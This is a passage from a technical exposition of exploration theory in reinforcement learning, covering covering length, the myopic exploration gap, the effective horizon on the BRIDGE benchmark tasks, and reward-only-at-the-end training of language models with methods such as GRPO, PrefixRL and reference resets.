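PPO, the policy-gradient method that failed on the longer locks, explores by drawing actions from its own policy. DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, explores by ε-greedy. Both can need exponentially many episodes on a lock, but they solve many other tasks. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) ran both on 155 tasks from common benchmarks in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. At least one of the two found an optimal policy within five million steps on 119 of the tasks. One task consists of the first 50 moves of the Atari game *Freeway*, with three actions per move. The hardest tasks of that size take about 10^25 steps, but PPO and DQN each solved this one in fewer than 1.5 million.

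The tasks that people choose may therefore differ from a lock in some important way, and researchers have proposed several measures of that difference.

### Tasks that a random walk covers

*When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) studies an agent that acts uniformly at random for a fixed number of steps, learns a Q-table from the data and then follows it greedily. The *covering length* L is the number of steps within which the random agent tries every action in every state with probability at least 1/2, wherever it starts. Even-Dar and Mansour had already proved that the time Q-learning needs grows as a power of L, about L^4.3 with the best choice of learning rate. Random exploration is therefore enough whenever L is polynomial in the size of the task.

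Liu and Brunskill proved that

L ≤ 8A ln(4SA) · [ 2 ln(2/φ_min) / ln(2/(2−λ)) + 1 ] · Σ 1/φ(s).

Here φ(s) is the long-run share of time that the random agent spends in state s, and φ_min is the smallest of these shares. The number λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the *Laplacian*, a matrix computed from the random agent's transition probabilities. It is small if the state space has a bottleneck, so that the agent rarely crosses from one large part to another. For example, suppose two rooms of 100 cells each connect only through one pair of neighbouring cells. An agent choosing among four directions then leaves its room in one step out of 400 on average. This slows exploration, but the delay grows only polynomially with the size of the rooms.

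The bound is polynomial if neither 1/λ nor 1/φ_min is exponentially large. Liu and Brunskill gave a simple condition, *locally symmetric actions*, which ensures that 1/φ_min is not. The condition holds if, for any two states, one can pair each action that leads from the first to the second with an action that leads back with the same probability. Most grid worlds satisfy it.

The corridor of eleven cells also satisfies the condition if the agent can walk without a time limit. The random agent then spends 1/11 of its time in each cell, λ is about 0.04, and the bound on L is 2.6 million steps. This bound is very loose, since the random agent takes only 110 moves on average to get from one end to the other. But it grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of cells, not exponentially.

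Random exploration can take exponentially long even when every state can be reached quickly. In Liu and Brunskill's counterexample, a chain of n states, one action moves the agent forward one state and the other returns it to the start. An agent that always moves forward crosses the chain in about n moves, but φ halves with each state, so a random agent needs about 2^n. Liu and Brunskill see the same structure in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player who dies returns to the start.

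By contrast, ε-greedy agents learn the Atari game *Pong* fairly easily. Suppose a state is just the angle at which the ball reaches the agent's paddle. The agent can return the ball at any angle by choosing where on the paddle to hit it, so if the opponent has a fixed response to each angle, every move has a counterpart that undoes it. This description ignores the ball's speed and the walls, so it makes the success of random exploration plausible but doesn't prove it.

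*Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to agents that follow what they have learned. It replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with a smoothed version, so that the greedy policy keeps trying every action without added noise. This policy's coverage of the states is at least a known fraction of a fixed reference policy's coverage. The guarantee is of little use if the reference policy almost never reaches some states, as on the lock.

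Coverage conditions are also stricter than necessary because they do not depend on the rewards. In a long corridor with the only reward in cell 4, an agent can learn the best policy without visiting the far end.

### A better policy nearby

An ε-greedy learner mostly visits states near its current greedy path. To improve, it needs only a better policy, not necessarily the optimal one, that its exploratory moves reach often enough. Dann, Mansour and colleagues quantified this idea as the *myopic exploration gap* α in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*.

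For a tabular problem, let π be the current greedy policy and let π_expl be the same policy with exploration noise added. Write μ^π(s, a) for the probability that π visits state s and takes action a at a given step. Then α is the largest possible value of

(V^π′ − V^π) / √c

over all policies π′ and all numbers c ≥ 1 that satisfy, for every state, action and step,

μ^π′(s, a) ≤ c · μ^π_expl(s, a) and μ^π(s, a) ≤ c · μ^π_expl(s, a).

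The constraint on π′ means that the exploring agent does whatever the better policy does at least 1/c as often. The constraint on π requires the same for the current policy, because the learner must know how good that policy is to tell that another is better. Detecting a difference of g between two values takes on the order of 1/g² informative episodes. If only one episode in c is informative, the total is c/g², which is 1/α².

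Dann and colleagues proved that the learner follows a bad greedy policy in at most about

H²d / α²

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where α is the smallest gap among the bad policies. The number d, the *Bellman eluder dimension*, measures how complex the function class is for the task, and in a tabular problem it is at most of order SA. The theorem covers a learner that refits its value function to all past data before each episode. Its function class must contain the optimal Q-function and be Bellman complete.

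Their lower bound is of order S/α², so no analysis of ε-greedy can improve the dependence on α. The proof is built around a task with two states, good and bad. Action 1 keeps the agent in the good state, and any other action sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. If the agent is still in the good state at step h and takes action 1, it earns a reward of 1 with probability 3/8. Up to step h, leaving the good state or being in the bad one earns 1/(8h) per step. An agent that leaves immediately therefore earns 1/8 in total, compared with an average of 3/8 for one that stays.

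The learner starts with one sample of every action in both states at every step. With probability 5/8, its sample of the big reward is zero. Its estimates then favour leaving the good state at every step, and all later samples agree with them until the learner stays for all h steps by chance. This happens with probability (ε/A)^h per episode, so with two actions, ε = 0.1 and h = 10, the expected wait is about 10^13 episodes. The factor S comes from having many copies of the task, visited at random.

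For any task with A actions,

α ≥ (ε/A)^(H/2) · (V\* − V^π),

because ε-greedy plays any given sequence of H actions with probability at least (ε/A)^H. The corresponding c is at most (A/ε)^H. (The corollary prints the inverse, (ε/A)^H, which must be a misprint because c is at least 1. The proof has the correct expression.) On the 20-step lock with two actions and ε = 0.1, a greedy policy that is wrong in every state has 1/α² of about 10^26, which matches the waiting time found earlier for that case. With ε tuned to the number of episodes T, the regret in the worst case grows as T^((H+1)/(H+2)). For H = 20, halving the average regret then takes about four million times as many episodes.

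The gap is much larger if the agent's actions barely affect its next state. If switching to another action changes the probability of any next state by a factor of at most δ, then c is at most Aδ^H/ε. For H = 20, two actions and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 53 when δ is 1.05 and 21 million when δ is 2. The lock has no finite δ, since the correct action leads to a state that the wrong one never reaches.

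### Rewards along the way

Adding rewards can also raise α. Dann and colleagues imagine breadcrumbs every B steps along the best path, each worth 1/(2H) when the agent first reaches it. Any policy that falls short misses at least one crumb or the goal, and it can get there by changing at most B actions. This gives

α ≥ (1/(2H)) · (ε/A)^(B/2).

The exponent now depends on the distance between intermediate rewards instead of the length of the task. The table applies this formula to the 20-step lock with two actions and ε = 0.1. It omits a factor of less than three for wrong exploratory actions at the other steps.

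| Rewards on the lock | 1/α² |
|---|---|
| A crumb at every step | 32,000 |
| A crumb every 2 steps | 640,000 |
| A crumb every 5 steps | 5.1 × 10^9 |
| A crumb every 10 steps | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Only the final reward | 1.0 × 10^26 |

A trail of small rewards that leads somewhere other than the goal has the opposite effect. While the agent is still learning to follow the trail, α is large and progress is quick. Once its greedy policy collects every small reward, the only better policy is the one that goes to the goal, and α falls back to about (ε/A)^(H/2).

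Practitioners often add rewards that can't mislead the agent in this way. In *potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and gives the agent an extra reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. If Φ is zero at the start and end of every episode, these extra rewards sum to zero over the episode, so they don't change any policy's value. But they don't change α either, because α depends on the rewards only through the values of policies.

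Dann and colleagues attribute the practical success of shaping to the starting values of the table. On a lock where a wrong action ends the episode, the reward can be shaped so that the agent earns 1 for the correct first action, −1 for any later mistake and 0 for opening the lock. The total is still 1 for the whole code and 0 otherwise. This shaping makes a table of zeros optimistic from state 2 onward, since no later action can earn more than 0. Each mistake then lowers an entry to −1, and the agent needs on the order of H/ε episodes to learn the code, or 200 for H = 20 and ε = 0.1. If the table starts at −1, the shaping does not help, because a mistake changes nothing and the agent again has to guess the code.

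Training on other tasks can also substitute for intermediate rewards. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (2024) gives a polynomial lower bound on α for a learner that trains on a sufficiently varied set of tasks. On the lock, such a set could contain one task for each state, with a reward for reaching it. A policy that solves the task for state 7 takes the agent to state 7, and one exploratory action from there can reach state 8.

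### Random play as a guide

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan point out that α can be tiny even on an easy task. In their example, one path yields a total reward of H and another yields H − 1. A learner that has settled on the second path must change every action at once to do better, which makes α about A^(−H/2). But a learner that compares the available actions before settling on a path never settles on the second one.

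Their own measure starts from Q^rand, the Q-function of an agent that acts uniformly at random. It gives the expected reward for taking an action and then playing randomly to the end. In many of their tasks, in every state, the action with the highest Q^rand is optimal. To find the best policy on such a task, an agent only has to learn Q^rand.

The lock has this property as well. With two actions and 20 steps, Q^rand in state 1 is 2^−19 for the correct action and 0 for the wrong one. An agent can detect this difference only after it has played enough random episodes to see a success. A useful measure therefore must include the number of episodes needed to tell the actions apart.

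Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan obtain it from a simple algorithm for deterministic tasks, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP):

1. For every possible sequence of k actions, GORP plays m episodes that begin with that sequence and continue with random actions.
2. It averages the total reward for each sequence and permanently adopts the first action of the best one.
3. It repeats this for the next step, starting each episode with the actions it has already adopted, until it has chosen all H actions.

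This takes H · A^k · m episodes. If m_k is the smallest m for which GORP finds an optimal policy with probability at least 1/2, the *effective horizon* is

H_eff = the smallest value of k + log_A m_k over all k,

and GORP needs H · A^H_eff episodes. The effective horizon replaces the full horizon in the exponent.

To bound it, let Q¹ be Q^rand, and let Qᵏ be the result of applying the Bellman equation to it k − 1 times. This corresponds to planning k − 1 further steps exactly before random play takes over. If acting greedily on Qᵏ is optimal and no reward is negative, then

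H_eff ≤ k + max log_A [ Qᵏ(s, a) V\*(s) / Δᵏ(s)² ] + log_A [ 6 log(2HAᵏ) ],

where Δᵏ(s) is the difference in Qᵏ between the best action and the next best. The maximum is over all actions in the states that an optimal policy visits. The middle term reflects the number of random episodes it takes to see a difference of Δᵏ through the noise.

On the 20-step lock with k = 1, the first two terms add up to 20, so the effective horizon is no improvement over the full horizon. If every correct action earns a reward of 1 instead, Q^rand in state 1 is about 2 for the correct action and 0 for the wrong one. The two terms then add up to 4.3, and the bound, with the last term included, falls from about 550 million episodes to about 10,000.

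The result is the same if the agent receives all these rewards together at the end of the episode, since GORP uses only the total reward. Delayed reward is therefore not a problem in itself, as long as partly correct sequences earn some reward.

A decoy reward makes a longer lookahead necessary. If a wrong first action on the lock earns 0.01, it has a higher Q^rand value than the correct one. The estimate for the correct action doubles with each further step of planning and first exceeds 0.01 at k = 14, so GORP has to try 16,384 sequences just to choose its first action.

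*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that on a deterministic tree with a final reward of 0 or 1, it is always optimal to act greedily on Q^rand, the probability that random play after a given action ends in success. Q^rand is positive exactly when a successful ending is still reachable after the action, so an agent that always picks the largest value reaches a success if one exists. The theorem assumes that the agent knows Q^rand, but estimating it takes exponentially many episodes on a tree with one rewarding leaf.

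No algorithm can improve much on GORP for every task with a given effective horizon. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan prove that, for any algorithm, some such task takes at least on the order of H²A^H_eff/H_eff steps, which is within a factor of about 2H_eff of what GORP needs. The tasks in the proof are trees with exponentially many states. On a task with few states, a long effective horizon hinders only random exploration. For example, Q-learning with optimistic starting values opens the 20-step lock within 21 episodes.

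### Predictions for 155 benchmark tasks

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan built a dataset called BRIDGE to test whether the effective horizon predicts what deep reinforcement learning can do. It contains 155 deterministic tasks, with 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (procedurally generated games) and 33 from MiniGrid (small grid worlds). A program listed every state and transition in each task, sometimes tens of millions of them, so that the researchers could calculate Q^rand and the optimal policy exactly.

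Acting greedily on Q^rand was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO solved 80 of these 104 (77%) but only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

The next table compares several bounds with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed on the tasks they solved. A rank correlation of 1 means that a bound orders the tasks perfectly by difficulty. The "typical error" is the median factor by which the bound and the actual number differ. The *planning window* W is the number of steps an agent must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards.

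| Bound on the number of steps | Rank correlation, PPO | Typical error, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, HA^H/2 | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 0.15 | 5.5 × 10^10 |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 0.27 | 3.9 million |
| Planning window, H²A^W | 0.69 | 110,000 | 0.58 | 80,000 |
| Optimistic exploration, SAH | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 | 31 |
| Effective horizon, H²A^H_eff | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 | 67 |

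The effective horizon ranks the tasks by difficulty best, about as well as PPO and DQN results predict each other (0.77). The bound for optimistic exploration is closer in absolute size but does little to predict which tasks are harder. Covering length does poorly on both counts, which suggests that most of these tasks are easy for some reason other than random play reaching every state. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan left out the myopic exploration gap because they knew of no easy way to calculate it for an arbitrary task.

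They also used each bound to predict whether an algorithm would solve a task at all. With the best cutoff, predictions based on the effective horizon were correct in 86% of cases for PPO, compared with 75% for the planning window. Accuracy for DQN was also 86%, but this is hardly better than the 85% for covering length, and always predicting success would have been correct in 75% of cases.

In a further test, PPO and DQN were trained on 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with shaped rewards. The effective horizon's predictions of the change in the number of steps had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual change for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window's predictions had a lower correlation for PPO (0.20) but a higher one for DQN (0.70). The effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while predicting no change would typically have been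 off by a factor of 1.3 and 1.9. The effective horizon therefore gives some indication of which shaped rewards help most, but not of how much they help.

Strict potential-based shaping can't affect GORP, because without discounting and with a potential of zero at the end of every episode, it subtracts the same constant from the total reward of every action sequence that GORP compares. The predicted changes must come from shaping that doesn't meet these conditions, or from slack in the calculated bounds.

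### Tasks with random outcomes

GORP needs to return to exactly the same state many times, which is usually impossible if transitions are random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with an algorithm called shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning (SQIRL). SQIRL collects episodes that follow the policy learned so far and then continue at random. It fits a function, such as a neural network, to predict the total reward from the state and action, whereas GORP averages the rewards for each action sequence. The fitted function estimates Q^rand even for states that the agent has never seen. SQIRL then refits the function k − 1 times to the immediate reward plus the best predicted value of the next state, and adopts the greedy policy for the current step.

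The effective horizon for random transitions is the smallest value of k + log_A(1/Δ²) over all k, where Δ is the smallest difference in Qᵏ between the best action and the next best in any state. This assumes that the total reward is at most 1. For a tabular task, SQIRL gets within ε of the best policy in about

k H³ S A^(H_eff + 1) / ε

steps. The theorem also covers neural networks, provided that they predict well on new states from the same distribution as their training data. Guarantees for algorithms with exploration bonuses usually need stronger assumptions about the function class.

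Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues tested this on the BRIDGE tasks with *sticky actions*, where the environment repeats the agent's previous action with 25% probability at each step. In more than half of the tasks, acting greedily on Q^rand still achieved at least 95% of the best possible reward. PPO solved 96 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. The number of steps SQIRL needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN.

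SQIRL had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers tuned k and m separately for each task. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning rather than a practical replacement for it. On six full-length Atari games, where nobody can calculate the effective horizon, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN on three and lower than both on two.

### Judging a task before training

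A practitioner cannot use any of these measures to predict whether random exploration will work on a new task. Calculating the bound on covering length requires the transition probabilities, and α requires the value of policies that the agent has not yet found. Calculating the effective horizon requires the full table of states and rewards, which is enough to compute the optimal policy. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) shows that a learner can explore almost entirely by following its current policy if its function class fits the values closely enough. However, its bound on the number of samples depends on how the algorithm behaves as well as on the task.

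The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation between states. It is about as long for the corridor with a time limit as for a lock, although a neural network can learn the corridor much faster.

The results also depend on which tasks people turn into benchmarks. Game designers usually let beginners score early, and researchers tend to keep tasks on which their algorithms make some progress. The BRIDGE tasks are also short, with between 10 and 200 steps, because longer versions would have had too many states to list. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan found that an agent could not reach any reward within ten steps, and that a 20-step version had too many states. They therefore used 15 steps and adjusted the length of each step until an agent could reach a reward. Acting greedily on Q^rand was optimal in two-thirds of the BRIDGE tasks, but these are shortened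 video games and small grid worlds, and the proportion could be quite different for tasks that nobody designed to be learnable.

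## Language models rewarded only for the final answer

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming problems, with a reward only for a correct final answer. A solution can be thousands of words long, so the task looks like a long combination lock. The training still works on many problems, mainly because it starts from a model that already sometimes solves them.

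### Writing as a Markov decision process

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The horizon is the maximum number of tokens. At the end, a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Calculations are often simpler when whole reasoning steps count as actions.

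The possible texts form a tree like the one in the section on large state spaces, so the reward for a failed attempt doesn't show where the mistake was. A proof with a mistake in its last step gets the same reward of 0 as one that goes wrong in the first line.

Language models differ from the earlier examples in two ways. Training starts from a *base model* that has already learned from a large amount of text, so the initial policy is not uniform. The model also uses the same parameters for all problems, so what it learns on one can change its answers to another.

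### A hidden string of bits

*Reuse your FLOPs* proves a lower bound for a simple task of this kind. The model writes H bits and earns 1 only if they all match a hidden string. Training lasts T rounds, and in each round the model writes N complete answers, receives their rewards and updates its policy. For at least one hidden string, the final policy's expected reward falls short of the optimum by at least

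1 − (TN + 1) · 2^−H.

With 50 bits and a billion answers in total, the final policy's expected reward is below one in a million.

The proof extends the guessing bound from the combination lock to the policy that the learner returns. If all 2^H strings are equally likely, that bound limits the chance that any of the TN answers was correct to TN/2^H. If none was, the final policy can only guess among the remaining strings, of which there are at least 2^H − TN. The total chance of success is then at most

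TN/2^H + (1 − TN/2^H) · 1/(2^H − TN) = (TN + 1)/2^H.

This is an average over all strings, so at least one string is that hard. (The printed proof drops the factor in brackets and ends with a weaker bound, 1 − (TN + 2) · 2^−(H−1). Keeping the factor gives the bound above.)

*Reuse your FLOPs* states the result for *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from answers sampled from its current policy. But the argument does not depend on the update rule, so it applies to any algorithm that learns only from complete answers and their final rewards.

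### Starting from part of a correct solution

A learner can avoid the bound if it has a correct solution from an earlier training run or from another model. PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, adds a prefix of such a solution to the problem and lets the model write the rest. The update ignores the prefix tokens. On the hidden string, a prefix of 49 correct bits leaves one bit to guess. Once the model has learned that bit, a prefix of 48 again leaves only one unknown bit. The training from a demonstration of *Montezuma's Revenge* follows the same backward order.

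For a version that uses the natural policy gradient, the gap to the optimum after T rounds of N answers is at most of order

√( KL(μ‖π₀) / T ) + √( log(T|F|/δ) / N ).

Here π₀ is the base model, μ is a policy that reproduces the earlier solutions, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, F is a class of Q-functions that contains the true Q-function of every policy, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If the model starts by choosing 50 bits at random, the divergence is at most 50 · log 2, or about 35, so the first term does not grow exponentially with the number of bits.

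The theorem assumes that the learner already has the solution. Finding it by sampling would take 2^H attempts on average, so prefixes avoid this exponential sampling only if someone has already done it or the solution comes from elsewhere. Prefixes are more useful on problems that the base model solves rarely, but often enough for sampling to find a solution. If finding a solution takes up to R attempts per problem, the divergence is only about log R, which is 9.2 for 10,000 attempts.

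The experiments in *Reuse your FLOPs* were of this second kind. The researchers sampled answers from a Llama model with eight billion parameters until they had one correct solution to each hard problem. PrefixRL then reached the same training reward as the best alternative with half the computation, including the computation used for the initial sampling. The alternative first trained the model to imitate the solutions and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL's final training accuracy on the original problems, without prefixes, was more than three times as high.

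Training only on problems with prefixes also improved the model's answers to the same problems without them. A table could not do this, because it would hold no information about the states at the beginning of the solution. The model often used a different strategy from the one in the prefix, so it wasn't simply memorising the solutions.

### How a base model changes the odds

Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and each step is correct with the same probability, independently of the others. The table shows the average number of solutions a model must write to get one with every step correct.

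| Success per step | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^60 |
| 0.9 | 194 | 1.4 billion |
| 0.99 | 1.7 | 7.5 |

A base model that gets nine steps in ten right thus earns rewards often enough to learn from on the 50-step problem, although the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of steps, as it did on the lock. Real problems are easier than this calculation implies, since a problem can have many correct solutions and a model can notice and fix its own mistakes.

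Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure the quality of the starting point by its *response coverage*. For a policy π, this is

C = average over prompts x of 1 / π(Y\*ₓ | x),

where Y\*ₓ is the set of optimal responses to x. A small number is good. With one prompt and a success rate of 1 in 194, C is 194. With a second prompt that the model answers correctly half the time, C is the average of 194 and 2, or 98. A single prompt with a success rate of 10^−15 would make C enormous, however well the model did on all the others.

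Response coverage also limits how well one can do without training. Drawing N responses from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward misses an optimal response with probability at most C/N. Huang and colleagues therefore ask which training methods keep the number of samples and gradient steps polynomial in C.

### Groups in which every answer fails

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same problem. For a group of G answers with rewards R₁ to R_G, the method computes an advantage for each answer:

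Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

It then makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of eight answers is correct, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven have −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 (programs usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The problem then contributes nothing to the update, apart from any penalty for moving away from the base model.

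At a success rate of 1 in 194, 96% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, and it takes about 25 groups on average to get a useful one. At 1 in 10^15, it takes more than 10^14 groups. The model may still improve on such a problem by training on others, because it uses the same parameters for all of them.

### Changing the base model's chance of success

Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters by changing it. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, and one problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. They trained one copy of the model on the correct answer, trained another to make that answer less likely, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three with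 reinforcement learning, rewarding only the correct final answer.

In 128 test answers, the copy with extra training improved from 26.6% to 85.9% correct. The unmodified model went from 3.9% to 10.2%. The copy that had learned to avoid the answer stayed at 0%.

A second experiment used four models and the simpler task of producing a particular film quotation. The next table gives the share of outputs containing the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

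| Model | With extra training on the quotation | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% |

Copies trained against the quotation stayed at 0% in all four cases. The reward for Qwen2-7B was flat for about 40 training steps before it rose, much like the long flat start of policy gradient on the lock.

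The results agree with the calculation for GRPO at the extremes, but a lack of correct samples can't fully explain the unmodified model's 10.2% on the mathematics problem. At a success rate of 3.9%, more than a quarter of groups of eight would contain a correct answer, and Qwen2-7B learned the quotation almost perfectly starting from a slightly lower rate. Clay and colleagues did not isolate the reason for the difference. The models were also tested on the same problem they were trained on, so a model could score well by memorising "117".

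### When training destroys good coverage

A policy gradient can stall even if the base model often gives the best response. Huang and colleagues prove this with an example that has a single prompt, a separate softmax parameter for every response, and a target accuracy ε of at most 1/64.

| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second-best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
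| About 1/ε others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The response coverage is 6, so six samples are enough on average to see the best response. Huang and colleagues run REINFORCE with exact gradients and a learning rate α of at most 1/5. They also allow *KL regularization*, which subtracts a multiple 1/η of the divergence between the policy and the base model from the expected reward. Whatever the value of η, the method needs at least

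e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α √ε)

updates before the policy comes within ε of the optimum and stays there. On the way, the response coverage worsens from 6 to order e^(1/(4√ε)). Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*. Without regularization the bound is stronger, at (2/(315α)) · e^(1/(16ε)) updates.

The collapse begins because the derivative of the expected reward J with respect to the parameter for response y is π(y)(r(y) − J). J is about 1/2 at the start, so both good responses have an advantage of about 1/2. But the second-best one is twice as likely, so its parameter rises twice as fast, which increases its lead and makes it rise faster still. The useless responses lose probability, so the expected reward keeps growing.

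Once the second-best response has nearly all the probability, the best response has an advantage of only about 3ε. The gradient multiplies this advantage by the best response's probability, which is tiny by then, so recovery takes exponentially long. Li and colleagues' construction needed a long chain of states to make an optimal action this rare. Here a single decision is enough because the base model already assigns a higher probability to the wrong response.

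Strong regularization would prevent the collapse but keep the policy too close to the base model. The base model makes the second-best response twice as likely as the best one, whereas a policy within ε of the optimum must make the best response at least twice as likely as the second-best. With a fixed penalty, the policy can reach that ratio only if the penalty's weight 1/η is at most 3ε/log 4, or about 0.002 for ε = 0.001. A penalty this weak has little effect until coverage has already collapsed.

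During the long plateau, the policy still earns about 1 − 3ε, so for ε = 0.001 the exponentially long wait adds only about 0.003 to the reward. The example also depends on graded rewards, such as the scores people or other models give to essays. If every response is either right or wrong, all correct responses have positive advantages and all wrong ones have negative advantages. An exact, unregularized gradient step with separate parameters for each response then always makes a correct response more likely. This may not hold for a language model, because its responses share parameters.

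### Resetting the reference model

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to regularize strongly, but towards a recent version of the policy instead of the base model. Training proceeds in stages, and at the start of each stage the current policy becomes the new reference. If each stage finds the exact optimum of its regularized objective, the next policy is

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(η r(x, y)).

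This is the natural policy gradient for a single decision. Each stage multiplies the ratio of the best response's probability to the second-best's by e^(3εη), so the best response's probability never falls. After t stages, the gap to the optimum is at most log C/(ηt), where C is the base model's response coverage. With C = 6, η = 1 and ε = 0.001, this bound falls to ε after about 1,800 stages.

In practice, the learner has to approximate each stage with sampled gradients. Huang and colleagues prove that a version of PPO with reference resets, and without PPO's usual limit on how strongly a single sample can affect an update, needs at most order CB³/ε³ gradient steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here B depends on the size of the features and the rewards. The number of samples is larger by roughly the number of features. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of a fixed set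 of features and that training adjusts only the weights on those features, but training a real language model usually changes the features too.

The next table compares the bounds for the example above, with α = 1/5. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

| Target accuracy ε | No regularization, at least | Fixed reference, at least | With resets, order 1/ε³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 | 1 | 10^6 |
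| 0.001 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 680 | 10^9 |
| 0.0001 | 10^270 | 5.7 × 10^10 | 10^12 |
| 0.00001 | 10^2,713 | 5.4 × 10^34 | 10^15 |

The guarantee for resets is better than the lower bound for a fixed reference only at very high accuracy, but in a numerical test resets helped at much lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues changed the example so that the second-best response earned 0.8 and the best one had a starting probability of 1/16. With exact gradients and a fixed reference, the policy took 7,364 updates to reach a reward of 0.99. It took 2,911 updates with a reset every 100 updates and 520 with a reset every 10.

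Resets can preserve a base model's coverage but can't add to it. If C is 10^15, the bound on the number of samples is at least 10^15.

### Rewards for correct steps

One option for problems that the base model almost never solves is to reward the correct first part of a wrong answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a second model to find the first incorrect step. A correct answer still receives a reward of 1. A wrong answer receives a smaller reward, α, at the end of its correct first part, so the update can encourage the correct steps and discourage only what follows. Even a group of answers that are all wrong can therefore change the policy.

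Liu and colleagues study a tree of H reasoning steps with few correct paths. They prove that, ignoring logarithms, standard policy optimization needs at least order 2^H/H samples when the only reward comes at the end, and at most order H when correct prefixes are rewarded. For H = 50 and without constants, that is 2.3 × 10^13 samples compared with 50. As on the lock, intermediate rewards let the algorithm find a correct path in short segments instead of having to guess the whole path at once.

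This only works if wrong answers often begin correctly. Among 3,000 wrong answers from training, Liu and colleagues found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct part made up 34% of the steps. They also found that on eight of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, all 32 ordinary attempts failed, but at least one of 32 new continuations from a correct prefix succeeded. Continuing from prefixes involved far more attempts, up to 1,024 per problem, so ordinary sampling might also have solved some of the eight with as many attempts.

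Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for reaching any of five milestones in the solution to their AIME problem. The unmodified model then reached 92.2% correct instead of 10.2%. The copy that had learned to avoid the answer still never got it right, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. On the quotation task, a reward for similarity to the target raised Qwen3-1.7B from 10% to nearly 50%. The same reward made the result worse for the copy with extra training, probably because an almost correct quotation earned almost the full reward.

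The difficulty of learning from a final reward depends on what the reward measures as well as on its delay. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies learners that receive a fixed set of past episodes of H steps, each with a single number at the end. If that number is a noisy measure of the sum of the rewards at each step, on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes are enough, provided that the data cover the actions of a good policy well. This is only a factor of H more than with a separate reward at each step. If the final number is 1 only when every step succeeds, any learner may need on the order of 2^H episodes, even when the data contain each correct action about as often as the best policy takes it. A mathematical proof is closer to the second case, since one wrong step can invalidate it.

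Step-by-step rewards need a reliable source, however. Clay and colleagues could write an accurate reward because they had one problem and knew its solution. Liu and colleagues point out that models that grade reasoning steps often give biased scores. They use such a model only to locate the first error, which researchers can check against a known answer.

### Widening coverage first

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses partial credit only in a preliminary stage. The researchers chose problems that a four-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. During the first stage, a copy of the same model scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a human-written solution, which the model in training never saw. In one version, each part of the answer received credit for how much it raised the score. After 230 updates, the researchers switched to ordinary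 training, with a reward only for a correct final answer, for another 500 updates.

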